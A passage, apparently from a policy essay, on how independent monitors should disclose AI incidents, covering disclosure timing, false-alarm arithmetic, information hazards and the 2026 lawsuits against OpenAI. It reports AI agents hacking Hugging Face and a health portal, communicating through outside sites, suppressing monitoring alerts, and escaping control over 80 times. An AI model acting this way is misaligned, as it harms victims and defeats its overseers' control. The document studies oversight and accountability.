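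The researchers and Reuters had refused to show OpenAI the report in advance, and the company said it therefore couldn't respond meaningfully. This was a drawback, because OpenAI could have told the researchers whether the agents were in training or being tested, which they couldn't determine themselves. But OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks, and it might have used the notice to publish its own version first.

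Publishing can also bring legal trouble. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed two of its critics, the advocacy group Encode and the watchdog The Midas Project. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company demanded their communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, among others. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for evidence in its dispute with Elon Musk, including ties between the groups and its competitors. Such a demand could expose a monitor's sources, so a monitor should keep as few records identifying them as possible.

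A private warning to the developer is better when the details would help an attacker. If METR finds a hole in a company's monitoring, the company should have time to close it before anyone else reads about it. The company might do nothing, so software security researchers set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Ninety days would be far too long if agents were still breaking into other people's computers, but a monitor could allow a few days and tell the victims immediately. OpenAI already knew what the wiki researchers would have told it, so a private warning without a deadline would have given it no new information.

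A government can demand records and sometimes order changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has invited anyone with information about AI cybersecurity incidents to submit it through his office's website (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But the monitor may never learn whether anyone read its report, and the government may keep the finding secret or want the capability for itself. A treaty body could compare the report with what its member states send, though it would probably need their agreement to act.

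The three uses can follow one another. A monitor that found agents posting stolen passwords could tell the developer and the victims the same day, send the evidence to a regulator the next day, and publish its findings a week later with the passwords removed.

### How often an alarm would be false

A monitor should work out how likely it is to be right before it tells anyone. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 sites look suspicious and 1 per cent of them, or 100, hide a dangerous project. One indicator, such as an unusual order for cooling equipment, flags 80 per cent of the dangerous sites. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless sites that it also flags. The monitor needs to know:

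chance that a flagged site is dangerous = dangerous sites flagged ÷ all sites flagged

| Test | Dangerous sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator, 5% false alarm rate | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| One indicator, 0.5% false alarm rate | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| Two independent indicators that must agree, each with a 5% false alarm rate | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

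When harmless sites outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to one, most alarms are false, even if an indicator catches 80 per cent of dangerous sites and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 sites, it would flag 80 dangerous sites and 495 harmless ones. A monitor that published all 575 names would wrongly accuse the owners of those 495 sites. Even with a much better indicator, almost four in ten accusations would be wrong. Requiring two indicators to agree reduces false accusations further, but the monitor then misses 36 of the 100 dangerous sites instead of 20.

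In practice nobody knows what share of suspicious sites is dangerous. If it were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the 62 per cent in the table would fall to 14 per cent, even though the indicator would be just as good.

A monitor shouldn't publicly name a site on the strength of one indicator unless it has good evidence that the indicator almost never gives a false alarm. A 14 per cent chance that a site is dangerous is still a good reason to buy another satellite image or ask the owner a question, and it may justify an inspection. MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. If each inspected site had a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, 20 inspections would find about three dangerous sites, compared with about 12 if the chance were 62 per cent. An inspection that finds nothing wastes some time and goodwill, but the draft also permits military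 strikes, and a strike on a harmless site would be a disaster.

### Could a correct warning do harm?

Even a correct warning can make things worse if it speeds up a race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. A disaster is more likely the less care the winner has taken. They found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. For example, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety work.

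But the model leaves out government action and binding agreements, which warnings are often meant to prompt. Two developers could hardly agree to slow down if neither could check what the other was doing. Leading developers also already learn a lot about one another from released products and the staff they hire.

Good information can also correct an exaggerated fear. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so correcting the error did not end the build-up.

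A monitor can reduce the risk that a warning speeds up rival companies by choosing what to publish. If a company's AI agents have escaped, reporting the escape gives rivals a reason to check their own agents. The report usually doesn't need to mention that the company is six months ahead, which would mostly give rivals a reason to hurry.

A correct warning can also do harm by helping an attacker. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term for risks that arise from spreading true information. Some information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, is dangerous because of its details. Bostrom also describes cases where the facts are already available and the harm comes from drawing attention to them.

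A published map of data centres could help saboteurs. They could find most of the addresses in permits and news reports, but a finished list would save them months of work and show which sites matter most. It would probably help small groups more than hostile states, which have their own satellites. To reduce the risk, a monitor could publish each site's town and total power, leave out the layout of the electrical equipment, and let an outside reviewer check the unpublished details.

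Deciding whether to publish descriptions of methods is harder. The wiki researchers published their findings with a tool for exploring the data, and some of the agents' posts were about getting around security restrictions. People could copy those techniques, and future AI models might pick them up from the web. But the posts had been on a public wiki since May, and the people who design such restrictions needed to see how the restrictions had failed. If nobody has yet exploited a flaw, however, the monitor should warn the developer before publishing it.

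### What moved companies and authorities in late 2026

OpenAI made its first big changes after the Hugging Face attack, which no outside monitor had predicted. In August it briefly paused some model training to add safety measures. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the company also says it slowed AI development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

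Outside researchers may have had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed. The company told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion six days after the wiki report came out, although it had known for at least four weeks. The report may have prompted the email, but OpenAI might have sent it that week anyway.

Authorities reacted to several kinds of warning at once. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI developers, citing both the incidents and insiders' warnings. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. About a week later Bonta announced that he had subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.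 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop it from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If the court agrees, private assessors could gain a power over OpenAI that no contract has given them.

### The evidence behind California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means harm to a whole community or a large number of people. The facts behind the suit came from several sources.

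| Fact or allegation | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then said its agents were responsible |
| About 700 agents took part | METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's records |
| Agents used outside websites in unintended ways, including to communicate | Outside researchers found some cases and OpenAI found others |
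| An agent broke into an Australian health statistics portal | OpenAI told the Australian government, and the prime minister told the public |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI published this in October |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |

California's suit relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements, some public and some made to the state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* credits both OpenAI and "third parties" with finding further attacks after the one on Hugging Face. The state could probably have sued without the third parties' findings, but they help it argue that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case.

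The most damaging number, more than 80, came from the state's own contact with OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to California, this is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered. But it is still OpenAI's own count. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

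The state got little detail beyond the number. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, OpenAI showed METR and Redwood Research, which had no legal power over it, much more about one incident than it showed the state about any incident. OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

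### What a court can add

The fines alone may not worry OpenAI much. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

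Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also be useful if a judge ordered OpenAI to improve its monitoring, or if the exchange of evidence before trial produced a fuller account of what happened. The public might never see that account if the two sides settle.

Private groups have also sued. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint in that suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), bases its account of the incidents largely on press reports, including one that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. A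 monitor's published findings could be useful evidence in such cases even if the monitor never sues.

Unlike the attorney general, these groups must show that they lost money or property to sue under California's unfair competition law. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time countering a practice that threatens its existing mission. A monitor that had spent weeks tracing a company's escaped agents might therefore qualify, but it would have to show that it did the work for its mission and not just to prepare the lawsuit.

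Lawsuits that rely on a company's own disclosures could also make companies disclose less. OpenAI published reports about its agents' behaviour, and California then quoted them against it. Lawyers at a rival company might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing, or not to look too hard for incidents. A legal duty to report would remove much of that choice. California's SB 53 created one in 2025, but as enacted it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so it would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion as a loss of control.
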